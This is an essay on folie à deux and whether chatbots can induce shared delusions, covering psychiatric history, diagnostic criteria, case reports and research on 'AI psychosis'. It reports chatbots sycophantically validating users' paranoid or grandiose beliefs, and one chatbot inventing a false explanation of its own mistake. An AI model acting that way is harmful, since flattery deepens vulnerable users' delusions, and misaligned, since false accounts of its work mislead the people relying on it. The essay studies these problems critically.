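# Does a shared delusion need two believers? Folie à deux and the chatbot as inducer

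## What a shared delusion is, and how chatbots came into the discussion

Folie à deux (French for "madness of two") is a psychiatric syndrome in which two closely associated people have the same or similar delusions. The French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret named it in 1877. It is rare, or at least doctors rarely notice it, and nearly everything known about it comes from reports of single cases. *Trouble psychotique partagé atypique* (Bugeme, Seck and colleagues, 2017) states that 242 were published between 1877 and 2005. Most pairs are relatives. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* (Schopfer and Eshmawey, 2022) cites a literature review in which 97.6% of cases arose within a nuclear family.

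*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* quotes the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which defines a delusion as a fixed belief "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Philosophers dispute whether every delusion is a belief, but the definition captures what clinicians look for, which is an idea's resistance to correction more than its falsity. *A loucura como fenômeno transindividual* (Costa Pereira, 2006) points out that an earlier edition of the manual did not count a belief as a delusion if other members of the person's culture commonly accepted it. So two people can share a delusion, but a belief held by a whole culture does not count as one, and it is unclear how widely a belief must be shared before it stops counting.

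Clinicians call the person they take to be the source of the delusion the inducer, or primary, and the person who takes it up the secondary. Nineteenth-century writers called them the "active" and "passive" parties. Pronier's *Étude sur la contagion de la folie*, an 1892 Geneva thesis based on 104 cases, defined the active party as the one who gives and the passive party as the one who receives, whatever the mental state of either beforehand.

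### The three conditions of 1877

Living with a deluded person does not usually make anyone deluded. Suresh Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues (2005) observe in *Folie à deux* that many people with schizophrenia live with their families, and that the relatives do not adopt their delusions. Lasègue and Falret wanted to know what was different about the few who do, and named three conditions.

Lasègue and Falret held that a delusion is shared only when a more active and intelligent person imposes it on a more passive and less intelligent one. The two must also live closely together for a long time, cut off from outside influence, and the delusion must be plausible. A story about scheming neighbours or a stolen inheritance can pass from one person to another, but one about thoughts broadcast by radio probably cannot. Lasègue and Falret also described a motive. In a passage that Costa Pereira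 quotes, they wrote that nobody yields to the pressure of madness without glimpsing in it the fulfilment of a cherished dream.

These are conditions for transmission. Pronier made this explicit by comparing the process to the spread of a plant, which needs a seed, soil and a way for the seed to reach the soil. The seed was the active party's insanity, the soil was the passive party's state of mind, and their relationship brought the two together.

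Of the conditions, isolation has the strongest support from later evidence, and reviewers still list it as the main risk factor. The evidence for dominance is weaker. Schopfer and Eshmawey cite a 1995 review in which the child was the secondary in 73.7% of parent–child pairs, as one would expect if authority matters. But Bhutani and Huremovic (2021), in *Folie a Deux*, report that studies found no difference in age or sex between inducers and secondaries. The evidence for dominance is also somewhat circular, since a psychiatrist who meets two deluded people at once may well decide which is the inducer by which one does the talking.

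### Gralnick's four types

In 1942 the psychiatrist Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 cases of folie à deux and set out four types that European psychiatrists had distinguished in the 1880s. Most later case reports use his list.

| Type | How the delusion arises | What follows separation |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed (*folie imposée*) | A psychotic person passes the delusion to a mentally sound one, who hardly resists | The secondary tends to give the delusion up |
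| Simultaneous (*folie simultanée*) | Two predisposed people become deluded at the same time but independently | The definition is silent |
| Communicated (*folie communiquée*) | The secondary resists for a time, then accepts the delusion and builds on it | The secondary keeps the delusion |
| Induced (*folie induite*) | A person who already has delusions, often a hospital patient, adds those of another patient | The definition is silent |

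The names can be misleading. Lasègue and Falret gave their paper the alternative title *folie communiquée*, but they described the type that later authors call imposed. "Induced" in the last row is also narrower than in everyday clinical use, since clinicians speak of an inducer in the imposed and communicated types as well.

The simultaneous type does not fit with the rest because it has two believers but no inducer. The French psychiatrist Emmanuel Régis, who named it in 1880, described people who live together, face the same harmful circumstances and become deluded together, without either having influenced the other ("sans que l'une ait influencé l'autre", in Pronier's summary). Gralnick nevertheless defined folie à deux as a whole by the transference of delusional ideas from one person to another, which excludes the simultaneous type, the second in his own classification. Reviews still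 repeat this mistake, stating that in all four types a dominant partner starts the delusion and a submissive one accepts it. Either simultaneous cases are not folie à deux, or folie à deux does not require an inducer.

The type may be a fiction, because two people who share a home and talk every day are unlikely to form matching delusions without influencing each other. Pronier records that a contemporary, Knittel, had already found many cases between the types. But if the influence ran in both directions, each person would make the other worse, and there would still be no inducer in the classical sense.

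### A mother and her son

A London case published in 1999 illustrates the imposed type. A 47-year-old woman from the Seychelles, who shared a flat with her adult son, saw a psychiatrist after a year of headaches. She blamed them on chemicals that she believed her neighbours were feeding into the flat to drive her out. She said the trouble had begun with a dead animal outside the front door and bicycle grease on the step. Months later she noticed an "orangey" smell and brown stains on the letter box and window frames, and then vibrations that followed her around the flat, which she put down to a large fan under the floorboards. She sealed the front door and several windows with masking tape, and tried to sleep on a pile of telephone directories on the kitchen worktop.

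At first her son did not believe any of it. He thought she was unwell and suggested that she see a doctor. He took the dead animal and the chemicals for somebody's joke. Then he saw how upset she was and changed his mind. He called a plumber twice, and also the gas board and a health inspector. By his second interview he said he believed 80–90% of her story. He had apparently witnessed some of it himself: he had found the animal, had been the first to notice the stains, described the same smell, and occasionally felt the vibrations when he stepped close to his mother. When her doctors wanted the power to detain her for longer, he refused consent as her nearest relative.

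She took an antipsychotic and improved, and his beliefs disappeared without medication. She later relapsed twice. At the last follow-up she was ill again, but he reported nothing unusual and no longer thought the neighbours were persecuting her.

Her doctors classed this as imposed psychosis, and the best evidence for that is that his belief faded along with hers. Other details fit less well. He resisted at first, which is characteristic of the communicated type, and he was only partly isolated because he had contact with other adults outside the home. Her recovery also coincided with a two-month hospital stay, so it is hard to tell whether he gave up the belief because she had or because she was out of the flat. His belief did not return when she relapsed for the second time, so her conviction alone was not enough to produce it.

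He may not have had a delusion at all. He told staff that if they found his mother ill, she could have treatment, and if they found her well, that would prove the story about the neighbours true. His reasoning was strange, but he was waiting for evidence, so his belief was not fixed in the manual's sense.

### How the term reached chatbots

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer in fluent text using a large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of human writing. Shah and Morrin (2026) note in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* that worries about chatbots' effect on people with delusions came largely through the news media. The psychiatric term followed in July 2025, when Dohnány and colleagues, in *Technological folie à deux* (2025), described a feedback loop between user and chatbot that in extreme cases resembles folie à deux. They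 used the word "belief" of a chatbot only as shorthand for its capacity to role-play someone who has beliefs. By September, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) was citing the idea in its account of "AI psychosis", the popular name for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. The number of people affected is unknown. Shah and Morrin cite figures from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but these figures don't show whether the chatbot contributed to the symptoms. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) treats the comparison with folie à deux as closer to a figure of speech than a diagnosis, while *Speaking to no one* keeps the term for a form of relationship that does not need two believers.

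### Who holds the delusion, and what caused it

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "shared". Two colleagues who both have a cold share it in one sense, whether or not one gave it to the other. In the same sense, two parties share a delusion if both hold it, however each came to believe it. Inducing a delusion means causing someone to form or keep it. Some of the syndrome's names refer to sharing ("shared psychotic disorder") and others to inducing ("induced delusional disorder", "communicated insanity"). This causes no problem in the typical family case, where both are present.

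A psychiatrist can find out whether two people share a delusion by interviewing them separately and comparing what they say. To find out whether one induced it in the other, the psychiatrist needs to know who had it first and, if possible, what happens to the second person when the two are separated.

Suresh Kumar and colleagues tried to run that test in Kozhikode, India. A mother and her 20-year-old son both believed that their neighbours meant to kill them by witchcraft. She had been ill for eight years and he for four, which suggested that she was the source. The doctors put the two in separate closed wards, treated the mother, and kept the son off all drugs for nearly a week to see whether his psychosis was imposed or simultaneous. He got worse, so they had to medicate him, and he then recovered fully within a month. The doctors still classed the case as imposed, mainly because the mother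 was the dominant party and had cut her son off from other people, but they conceded that an inherited predisposition could have contributed to both illnesses. A week is a short trial, so his failure to improve without drugs does not show that his illness was independent of hers. The two clearly shared the delusion, but the cause of the son's remained uncertain.

Bhutani and Huremovic could not tell who was the inducer in the case of a 47-year-old woman and her mother, whom they met on a medical ward in New York State. Both women were afraid to go home, and the mother insisted that the hospital room was "tapped and wired". During the interview, first one and then the other seemed to be in charge. The psychiatrists still diagnosed a shared psychotic disorder. Even when the inducer seems clear, the influence may run both ways. Schopfer and Eshmawey judged that the daughter they treated in Geneva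 was the secondary, yet she reinforced her mother's delusions when she visited her mother's ward.

A case that Bugeme and colleagues report from Lubumbashi, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, shows another way the two questions can have different answers. A boy of 14 lived alone with his grandfather and uncle. The grandfather had dementia and believed that he was president of the republic and very rich. The uncle was dying of liver cancer and had delusions of persecution. The boy came to hold both sets of ideas, believing that people around him wanted him dead because he was the president and full of money. The report describes two inducers and one secondary. The boy also complained of pain in his right side and said that he saw himself vomiting blood. His doctors counted this among his delusions, but his uncle really did have the pain and vomit blood. If the boy got the idea from watching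 him, the uncle was the source of a delusion that he did not have himself.

That last combination, inducing a delusion without sharing it, is the relevant one for chatbots. A chatbot's replies could lead a user into a delusion, or keep one going, even if the language model believes nothing.

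## The view that both parties must hold the delusion

The traditional criteria for folie à deux exclude cases in which only one party holds the delusion. The psychiatrists Dewhurst and Todd proposed three criteria in 1956, and these were still used in case reports at the end of the century. The partners must have a close association, their delusions must be very similar in theme and content, and there must be unequivocal evidence that they "accept, support and share" each other's delusional ideas. A chatbot can produce sentences that accept and support a user's ideas, but if it believes nothing, it does not share them, and a user who becomes deluded while talking to it has the delusion alone.

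### Why insist on two believers

Requiring both parties to hold the delusion fits the word "shared", but a better reason for the requirement is that it distinguishes folie à deux from other delusions. Every delusion takes some of its content from outside the person who has it. Kasper Møller Nielsen and Lucy Osler, in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, quote the psychologist Paul Meehl's remark that nobody can have a delusion about Jesuits without having learned about Jesuits. They also mention James Tilly Matthews, whose delusions, recorded in 1810, concerned a machine called an "air loom" that was influencing him. Matthews must have learned about looms from somewhere, but nobody would call that source his inducer. If supplying the content of a delusion were enough, every deluded person would have dozens of inducers, including newspapers and television programmes. The view limits folie à deux to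 the unusual case in which the idea was already somebody else's delusion. The line could be drawn elsewhere, for instance at sources that can reply, but without some such line it is hard to say where the syndrome would end.

A deluded inducer also behaves differently from someone who only repeats a story. The mother in the London case put an electric fan by her front door to blow the chemicals away, and complained to the council. When the fumes later seemed to come from a ventilation shaft instead, she concluded that her neighbours had found out about the complaint and changed their tactics. Her son would have got a similar answer to any objection he raised. A source that did not hold the delusion would have less reason to defend it, and might drop the story as soon as the listener lost interest. Only evidence can show whether chatbots do drop it. If they do, the inducer's conviction is an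 active part of the syndrome, and a source without that conviction differs in kind from a deluded inducer.

There is also a practical reason to require two believers. *Folie À Trois* (Zuckerberg, Carter and colleagues, 2023) explains that the usual treatment for a shared delusion is to separate the people involved and treat all of them. A doctor who reads "folie à deux" in a patient's notes therefore knows to look for somebody else who is ill, perhaps at home and untreated, but there is no such person when the other party is a chatbot.

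### What the manuals require

Most psychiatrists diagnose using either the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM) or the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). Both manuals used to list folie à deux as a separate disorder, under other names, but neither does now.

| Criteria | Wording about the other party | Is a deluded inducer required? | Is it a separate disorder? |
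|---|---|---|---|
| Dewhurst and Todd (1956) | Partners "accept, support and share" each other's delusional ideas | Both partners must be deluded, but neither has to be the source | Yes |
| ICD-10 (1992), code F24 | One person has a "genuine psychotic disorder" and the other's delusions come from contact with that person | Yes | Yes, "induced delusional disorder" |
| DSM-IV (1994), code 297.3 | Someone close who has an "already-established delusion" | Yes | Yes, "shared psychotic disorder" |
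| DSM-5 (2013) | A partner with delusional disorder | Yes, and with that diagnosis | No, an example in a residual category |
| DSM-5-TR (2022) | An individual with "prominent delusions" | Yes | No, an example in a residual category |
| ICD-11 (in use from 2022), code 6A24 | None | No | No, part of delusional disorder |

ICD-10 has the most demanding criteria. The two people must have an unusually close relationship, share the same delusion and support each other in it. Timing or other circumstances must also indicate that the passive member acquired the delusion through contact with the active one. Dewhurst and Todd required only that the delusion be shared, so two people who became deluded independently and then supported each other would meet their criteria. ICD-10 explicitly excludes such cases, under the name *folie simultanée*.

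DSM-IV contains the clearest version of the two-believer view. In Zuckerberg and colleagues' account of its criteria, a delusion develops in someone who has a close relationship with a person whose similar delusion is "already-established", and no other mental disorder, drug or medical condition explains it better. The diagnosis applies only to the secondary. The psychiatrist must find that the other person had a similar delusion first, but does not have to prove that it passed between them.

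DSM-5 dropped the separate disorder but kept a line about "delusional symptoms in the partner of an individual with delusional disorder". Enoch, Puri and Ball (2020), in *Folie à deux (et folie à plusiers)*, place it under "other specified" psychotic disorders, a category for conditions that do not fit elsewhere. Read literally, the new line was stricter about the inducer than the old criteria, because it required delusional disorder. Most inducers with a diagnosis have a different one, schizophrenia being the most common, so the wording left out the typical case. The 2022 text revision removed this restriction. The Merck Manual's *Other Schizophrenia Spectrum and Psychotic Disorders* gives the current wording as a relationship "with an individual with prominent delusions".

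ICD-11 went further by merging induced delusional disorder and two other categories into a single diagnosis, delusional disorder, as Gaebel, Kerst and Stricker (2020) explain in *Classification and Diagnosis of Schizophrenia or Other Primary Psychotic Disorders*. The old name is still an index entry under the new code, according to CISMeF, a French catalogue of medical terms. But the definition, which Find-A-Code's *6A24 Delusional disorder* reproduces in its 2026 version, doesn't mention a second person. It requires a delusion that typically lasts at least three months and isn't due to a mood episode, a drug or another illness. A psychiatrist could give this diagnosis to someone whose delusion grew in conversations with a chatbot without deciding what part the chatbot played.

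This is only weak evidence against the two-believer view. Gaebel, who chaired the working group responsible for this part of ICD-11, and colleagues justify the merger on grounds of clarity, simplicity and clinical usefulness. They cite no discovery that inducers need not be deluded. The older wording is not strong evidence for the view either. *Folie à Deux and the Courts*, a review for forensic psychiatrists, describes the condition as "not well validated", which roughly means that nobody has shown that the criteria pick out a group of patients who have the same thing wrong with them.

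### Insanity and absurdity

Nielsen and Osler object to the phrase "technological folie à deux" because neither party fits its role. The phrase casts the chatbot as the inducer and the user as the secondary. They call this a "peculiar anthropomorphization", because an inducer is by definition psychotic and a chatbot is not. The phrase also loses Lasègue and Falret's distinction between the "insanity" of the inducer, who is ill, and the "absurdity" of the secondary, who has accepted an absurd idea from the inducer. Nielsen and Osler write that the chatbot is not insane and the user is "not only absurd".

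The complaint about anthropomorphism is the weaker of the two, because calling a chatbot an inducer attributes psychosis to it only if inducers must be psychotic, and that is the point in dispute. Dohnány and colleagues, who applied the word "belief" to chatbots only as shorthand, could answer that they meant to borrow the feedback loop from folie à deux but not the inducer's illness. Nielsen and Osler's remaining disagreement with them would then be about how much of folie à deux a comparison can leave out and still use the name.

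The complaint about the user is harder to answer, since it does not depend on what a chatbot is. Morrin and colleagues collected cases from news reports, and Nielsen and Osler see signs in them of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, and acute psychoses that come on suddenly and clear within weeks. Inducers have these illnesses, so if Nielsen and Osler are right, many users brought the delusion to the conversation, or at least the illness that produced it, and the chatbot went along with them. The user would then be the insane party in Lasègue and Falret's sense, and the chatbot would be closer to the absurd party, though it may not have accepted anything.

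All this rests on diagnoses inferred from journalism, as Nielsen and Osler acknowledge. A different kind of user, with no psychiatric history, could pick up a strange idea from a chatbot and drop it after a week away. That person would fit the secondary's role rather well. Nielsen and Osler regard it as an open question whether a chatbot can cause lasting psychosis in someone without a history or major risk factors. But in ICD-10, the secondary does not have a genuine psychotic disorder, and the delusion usually disappears when the two people are separated.

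Their account of delusion supplies another argument, and I would expect it to survive even if language models turned out to have beliefs.

Nielsen and Osler work in phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, and they think it superficial to define a delusion as a false belief. On their account, psychosis changes a person's whole sense of what is real and estranges them from the world they share with others. The odd belief is only the part that other people notice. They write that a chatbot has no perspective of its own and does not inhabit the world, so it has no shared world to lose touch with. It therefore could not be deluded even if it had beliefs. This is among the strongest reasons given for denying that a chatbot can be the second deluded party, but the same standard may also exclude many human secondaries.

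### Is the secondary deluded?

The doctors in the London case found that the mother and son met all three of Dewhurst and Todd's criteria. They also concluded that both were irrational but only the mother was psychotic. This conclusion repeats Lasègue and Falret's contrast and leaves the son's state of mind unclear.

In *Folie à deux and its Lessons for Two‐Factor Theorists* (2013), the cognitive scientist Robyn Langdon tried to say more precisely what is wrong with secondaries. The two-factor theory explains a delusion by two separate faults. The first supplies the idea. In the Capgras delusion, for instance, a person believes that an impostor has replaced a relative, and the theory traces this idea to a loss of the usual emotional response to a familiar face. The second fault, in evaluating beliefs, explains why the person does not reject the idea as absurd.

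Langdon applied the theory to published cases of folie à deux and found that most secondaries lack the fault that supplies the idea. They get the idea from the primary, perhaps through the same social influence that spreads any other belief. Such secondaries count as deluded only because the belief persists abnormally, even if only briefly in those who drop it soon after separation. Langdon suggests they may have difficulty suspending a belief long enough to weigh the reasons for and against it.

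On this account, whether the secondary is deluded depends on how they treat the idea after acquiring it, not on the inducer's state of mind. The same would hold if the idea had come from a novel. Abnormal persistence is also hard to establish. A secondary who lives with the primary hears the claim constantly from a trusted person and may hear little else, so continuing to believe it need not be abnormal. To call it abnormal, one would have to know that the secondary met good contrary evidence and kept the belief anyway.

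This matters in court, where a secondary's guilt can depend on whether he or she was deluded at the time. *Folie à deux homicide and the two-factor model of delusions* (Nielssen, Langdon and Large, 2013) reviews five cases of folie à deux that ended in homicide. In each, the primary appeared to be the source of the delusion. All the patients showed some impairment in evaluating beliefs, which suggests that the secondaries really were deluded. But some secondaries lost the belief so quickly that Nielssen and colleagues attributed it to motive rather than to a brain disorder. Both findings come from a few extreme cases studied in retrospect, and it is easy to find poor judgement in people once one knows that a killing followed.

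Bell, Raihani and Wilkinson (2021), in *Derationalizing Delusions*, offer grounds for a more radical doubt. They argue that ordinary social influence can produce beliefs as irrational and as firmly held as delusions in people with nothing wrong with them. Many secondaries are relatives of the primary and may share a genetic risk, they concede, but some have no known risk factors. In one case the parents of a man with amphetamine psychosis came to believe that his walls were bugged, and that he could tell which bricks held the listening devices by their "different look". In another, a person caring for someone with dementia came to believe

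 that neighbours kept burgling the house and then putting the stolen things back.

Bell and colleagues distinguish real delusions partly by how little they respond to the people around the patient. A belief that disappears when the secondary moves out responds to them very strongly. By that standard, the secondary who recovers on separation, long the textbook example of folie à deux, has something that resembles a delusion but is not one.

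Zuckerberg and colleagues describe patients in Philadelphia whose cases show how little evidence there sometimes is that a secondary is deluded. A woman with schizophrenia believed that a man she called "the businessman" had stolen her documents. Her sister, who had never met him, agreed and worried that he was listening to her telephone calls with the hospital. The doctors never examined the sister, and she eventually stopped answering calls. On the ward, the woman also said that staff hired by the businessman were going through her belongings. Another patient befriended her, began to say something similar about the staff "to a lesser degree", and stopped soon after the woman went home. The doctors did not know this second patient's diagnosis. She may have had a brief delusion or just believed a friend, since psychiatric wards do confiscate patients' possessions and her suspicion was not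 far-fetched.

Another difficulty is that the best evidence that both people are deluded tends to weaken the evidence that one induced the delusion in the other. The London son's recovery without drugs suggests that he got the belief from his mother, but it also casts doubt on whether he was deluded. The son in Kozhikode was certainly deluded, but he may have had an illness of his own. In the communicated type, the second person is supposed to be deluded and to have got the delusion from the first, but in practice a doctor would struggle to distinguish this from two independent illnesses.

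A defender of the two-believer view can adopt a weaker requirement, that the inducer must be deluded but the secondary need only believe the same thing. This fits the human cases, matches the structure of ICD-10, and still excludes a chatbot that believes nothing. But it gives up the argument from the word "shared", because one person has a delusion and the other has only a borrowed belief with the same content. The defender must then rely on the other reasons for the requirement: it gives the syndrome a boundary, a convinced inducer behaves differently, and there is a second patient to treat.

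### If delusions are not beliefs

Psychiatrists usually assume that holding a delusion means believing it, but some philosophers disagree. Gregory Currie has argued that at least some delusions are imaginings that the person mistakes for beliefs. Deluded people often don't act as they would if they believed their delusions. For example, a woman who insists that an impostor has replaced her husband may not try to find her real husband.

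Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie defended the view that delusions are beliefs. They pointed out that ordinary beliefs also guide action only in some circumstances, and that a deluded person may have other reasons for not acting. Lisa Bortolotti has similarly argued that a delusion can be irrational and still be a belief, since many everyday beliefs are badly supported and resistant to evidence.

If Currie is right, having a delusion means imagining something and wrongly thinking that one believes it. That would make it no easier for a chatbot to qualify, because the chatbot would need both an imagination and a view of its own mind that could be mistaken. A system that produced what a deluded character would say, without taking the character's beliefs for its own, would not be deluded.

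In a human pair, the inducer has an imagining, on Currie's account, while a secondary who takes the inducer's word for something presumably has an ordinary belief. Even a textbook case of folie à deux would fail the strict test, because the two would be in different states despite giving identical answers in separate interviews.

Someone who wants to keep the test therefore has reason to side with Bayne and Pacherie. The alternative is to define holding a delusion more loosely, as sincerely asserting an idea, sticking to it against the evidence and acting on it at least some of the time. Clinicians already use something like this definition, because an interview cannot reveal much more. But it makes the two-believer view harder to defend, because the more that holding a delusion consists in what a party says and does, the closer a machine can come to holding one, and the more the argument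 depends on sincerity.

### Criteria written for people

A natural reply to this view is that its criteria were never meant to cover machines. The DSM's current wording dates from March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the other criteria are older. When the DSM-IV committee wrote of "another person" with an established delusion, it was describing the only kind of inducer psychiatrists had met, not deciding to exclude chatbots.

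This is true, so the wording cannot show whether a chatbot could do to a user what an inducer does to a secondary. But a chatbot without delusions does not meet the published criteria for an inducer, and anyone who calls it one is extending the term.

The people who wrote the criteria knew that false beliefs could also come from liars, sermons and newspapers, so ignorance of other sources does not explain why they required a deluded inducer. Bell and colleagues describe an American scare of the 1950s in which people blamed pits in their car windscreens on H-bomb tests that had not happened. Researchers called such episodes "mass delusions" and studied them alongside mass hysteria, separately from folie à deux. The requirement of a close relationship would have excluded these episodes in any case.

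The criteria were not written for a source that talks privately with one person for months and answers each new worry, but has no delusion of its own. In the families that psychiatrists studied, the close relationship and the inducer's delusion nearly always occurred together. The criteria list both without specifying which one makes the secondary believe.

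## The view that the relation matters, not a second believer

Several writers on chatbots think the close relationship, rather than the inducer's conviction, keeps a shared delusion going. In their view, something very like folie à deux can develop between a person and a system that believes nothing, as long as the exchange has the right features.

Two groups have developed this view in detail. Dohnány and colleagues, who include psychiatrists at Oxford and researchers at Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, describe a feedback loop. Hugh Brosnahan, a bioethics researcher at the University of Otago, and Izabela Lipińska, an independent researcher in Warsaw, describe a type of relationship. Brosnahan and Lipińska present their account as an extension of the first, but the two accounts suggest different answers to the question of whether a chatbot could help a deluded user by disagreeing.

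### A loop between user and chatbot

In *Technological folie à deux*, published in *Nature Mental Health* in March 2026, Dohnány and colleagues propose a hypothesis they call bidirectional belief amplification. In their account, the process begins before the conversation, when developers tune a language model using people's ratings of its answers. Raters like to hear that they are right, so they reward agreement, and the model learns to agree with users more often than the facts warrant. This tendency, called sycophancy, is the chatbot's main contribution to this amplification.

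Suppose a user suspects her colleagues of plotting against her, and a chatbot replies that their behaviour does sound deliberate. People usually sound surer when they have better grounds, so a confident tone is some evidence that they are right. It is much weaker evidence from a chatbot, which often writes confidently whether or not it is right. Users also tend to underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are, so she may take the reply as independent support for her suspicion and state it more firmly in her next message.

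The software then passes the entire conversation back to the model, as it does on every turn, sometimes with stored information about her. The model now has to continue a text in which the plot is half established, so its next reply will probably go further than its last.

A belief about the chatbot can grow in the same way. If she comes to see it as a friend who understands her, she has less reason to doubt what it tells her, and she may spend less time with people who would disagree. Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be strongest in people who are already vulnerable. People with psychosis often form confident beliefs on little evidence, and socially anxious people may prefer a companion that cannot reject them.

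None of this requires the chatbot to believe in the plot. A microphone placed too near its loudspeaker will amplify a sound into a howl, though neither device has beliefs. In the chatbot's case, the transcript builds up but the underlying model does not change, and it would answer a stranger's first message as if the plot had never come up. So "bidirectional belief amplification" is a slightly misleading name, because only the user has a belief that gets stronger (unless chatbots do have beliefs).

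Dohnány and colleagues also call the result a "single-person echo chamber", in which users meet their own interpretations in distorted and amplified form. The phrase fits poorly with the *deux* in the paper's title, since folie à deux needs two parties and a single-person echo chamber has only one. The comparison also understates what a chatbot can do, because a chatbot, unlike an echo, can add new details to the story.

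### Three hundred simulated conversations

To test the loop, Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, talk to each other. One played a user with some degree of paranoia, and the other played the chatbot, in one of six personas that ranged from reinforcing paranoia to being merely inquisitive. Every conversation began with the simulated user reporting that her team had not invited her to lunch and wondering whether they meant to exclude her. Each conversation then ran for ten turns, and a separate copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. The group ran every pairing of personas ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

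They then checked whether paranoia in one message predicted paranoia in the next. It did so in both directions, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p < 0.001 for each). Simplified, the results were:

- user's paranoia = 0.374 × chatbot's paranoia in the previous message + other terms
- chatbot's paranoia = 0.450 × user's paranoia in the previous message + other terms

The other terms allow for which personas were talking, how far the conversation had got, and how paranoid the same speaker had already been.

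These coefficients show that each side influenced the other, but not that they amplified each other's paranoia. If the coefficients are read as points on the ten-point scale, a user message that is one point more paranoid makes the chatbot's reply 0.45 points more paranoid, and that reply adds about 0.17 points (0.450 × 0.374) to the user's next message. An effect that shrank this much each round would die out unless enough of each speaker's own earlier paranoia also carried over. The coefficients would be positive even if the two sides were calming each other down. Dohnány and colleagues tested whether paranoia grew by comparing the start of conversations with their end, separately for each pairing. The example conversation they print does escalate.

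The 0.450 coefficient also deserves more trust than the 0.374. The 0.450 measures how a chatbot's text responds to paranoid text from a user, and a chatbot would be responding in a real conversation too, so the simulation at least measures the right kind of thing. The 0.374 is supposed to measure how a person responds to a chatbot, but no person took part, and GPT-4o-mini wrote what a paranoid person might plausibly write next. Its training text presumably contains many stories in which a suspicious character becomes more suspicious when someone agrees with them, so it could produce an escalating script whether or not real people escalate in this way.

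A real user also has a life outside the conversation, so she can go to work the next day and find that the lunch was a misunderstanding, or lie awake all night and feel worse. The simulated user had only the transcript and its instructions. The rating measured how paranoid each message sounded, not whether the speaker would have dropped the suspicion if a colleague had explained the lunch.

Dohnány and colleagues also took a shortcut with the chatbot by instructing some copies to reinforce paranoia, reasoning that a long conversation might plausibly push a chatbot into that role. But supporting the hypothesis requires showing, among other things, that long conversations do this. The simulation shows what might happen after a chatbot has drifted, but doesn't measure how often an ordinary chatbot drifts that far.

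The group concedes that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking, and offers the study as groundwork for controlled tests. In the journal version, they conclude that "the chatbot" tends to adapt to a user's paranoia in potentially unhelpful ways. A preprint of *Technological folie à deux* attributed this tendency to GPT-4o-mini, which is closer to what they tested. They also cite studies with human participants, in which people's judgements shifted after they used biased AI systems and their moods followed the tone of a chatbot's replies. These studies make it more plausible that the chatbot influences the user in turn, but a change of mood is much less than a delusion. Better evidence has to come from real conversations between people and chatbots.

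### A relationship with nobody at the other end

In *Speaking to no one*, Brosnahan and Lipińska start from a different question and try to explain why chatbots' disclaimers don't work. Chatbots regularly tell users that they are not conscious and do not understand things as people do, but some users still treat them as someone.

Their explanation begins with what they call ontological dissonance, a conflict between language that suggests someone is there and the absence of anyone. They assume, without arguing for it, that chatbots have no subjective experience. They think the conflict arises from basic first-person language as well as expressions of affection, because even "I think" ordinarily signals a thinker.

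Brosnahan and Lipińska's first example has no emotional content. A user asks a chatbot for the SHA-256 hash of a number, a long code that a computer can calculate exactly. The chatbot gives the wrong hash. When the user objects, it says it mixed up the hash with another one it had "in cache", and when the user asks what that means, it says it was lazy and overconfident. They regard this explanation as false in a more important way than the original answer, because it describes a careless person who never existed.

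Most people deal with this conflict by treating the chatbot as a tool. Brosnahan and Lipińska use the double bind to explain why some people cannot. Gregory Bateson and colleagues proposed the idea in 1956 as part of a theory of schizophrenia. In a double bind, a parent might ask a child for a hug while stiffening and drawing back, so the child must either ignore the parent's body language or disobey the request. Leaving would feel like losing the parent, and the child cannot point out the contradiction without being punished.

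According to Brosnahan and Lipińska, an emotionally invested user is caught in a similar way. The chatbot's attentive replies encourage trust and disclosure, but recognising that nobody is listening would make both pointless. Stopping the conversation would feel like abandoning or losing someone. The user can raise the contradiction by asking whether the chatbot really understands, but it replies with a disclaimer in the same warm, attentive style, so the doubt becomes another topic of conversation.

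One way out is to decide that somebody is there but hidden. In a second example, a user tells a chatbot that it seems to understand her better than anyone, and it denies understanding things as people do. She suggests that it may be limited in what it can say, and when it mentions that it follows guidelines, she concludes that it is "restricted". She now treats its denial of understanding as evidence that it does understand. Lipinska and Brosnahan (2025) called this step "imaginative projection" in *The Ontological Dissonance Hypothesis*, an earlier statement of the theory.

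When such an interpretation settles and resists outside correction, they speak of *folie à deux technologique*. The user supplies the belief and the emotional investment, while the chatbot supplies confirmation and keeps the story continuous. They write, "The system does not need to believe in order to stabilise belief." On their account, the user and the chatbot share a form of relationship, not literally a delusion, and even the relationship is partly an imitation because only the user can take part in one. Nielsen and Osler's complaint that a chatbot is not psychotic has little force here, since this theory includes no psychotic inducer.

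This view uses "delusion" loosely. Brosnahan and Lipińska apply their analysis to a range of cases in which people treat chatbots as someone, and acknowledge that most would not meet clinical criteria. The central mistake their theory describes is also about the chatbot, whereas many reported delusions are about something else. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, mention a man of 47 who became convinced he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory after a chatbot repeatedly validated his ideas. He needed to think the chatbot was good at mathematics, but he did not need to think it was a person, so the double bind may have nothing to do with his case. The feedback loop would explain it more easily.

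The evidence for the theory is also thin. Brosnahan and Lipińska describe their argument as philosophical, not empirical, and in the journal they call the hash conversation "illustrative" and the one about understanding "stylised". The examples illustrate the double bind but don't show how often users experience it. They also offer a neurological explanation, though the rest of the account could stand without it. It is based on Iain McGilchrist's theory that the brain's left hemisphere favours internal consistency while the right keeps a person in touch with context.

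### Does pushback need something at stake?

Brosnahan and Lipińska claim that when a chatbot refuses or corrects a user, this usually fails to disrupt a delusional relationship because the chatbot has nothing at stake. A friend who disagrees may quarrel with the user, withdraw or be hurt. A chatbot can object and then carry on without losing anything. The user therefore experiences its objection as a procedure, much like an error message, rather than as opposition from somebody.

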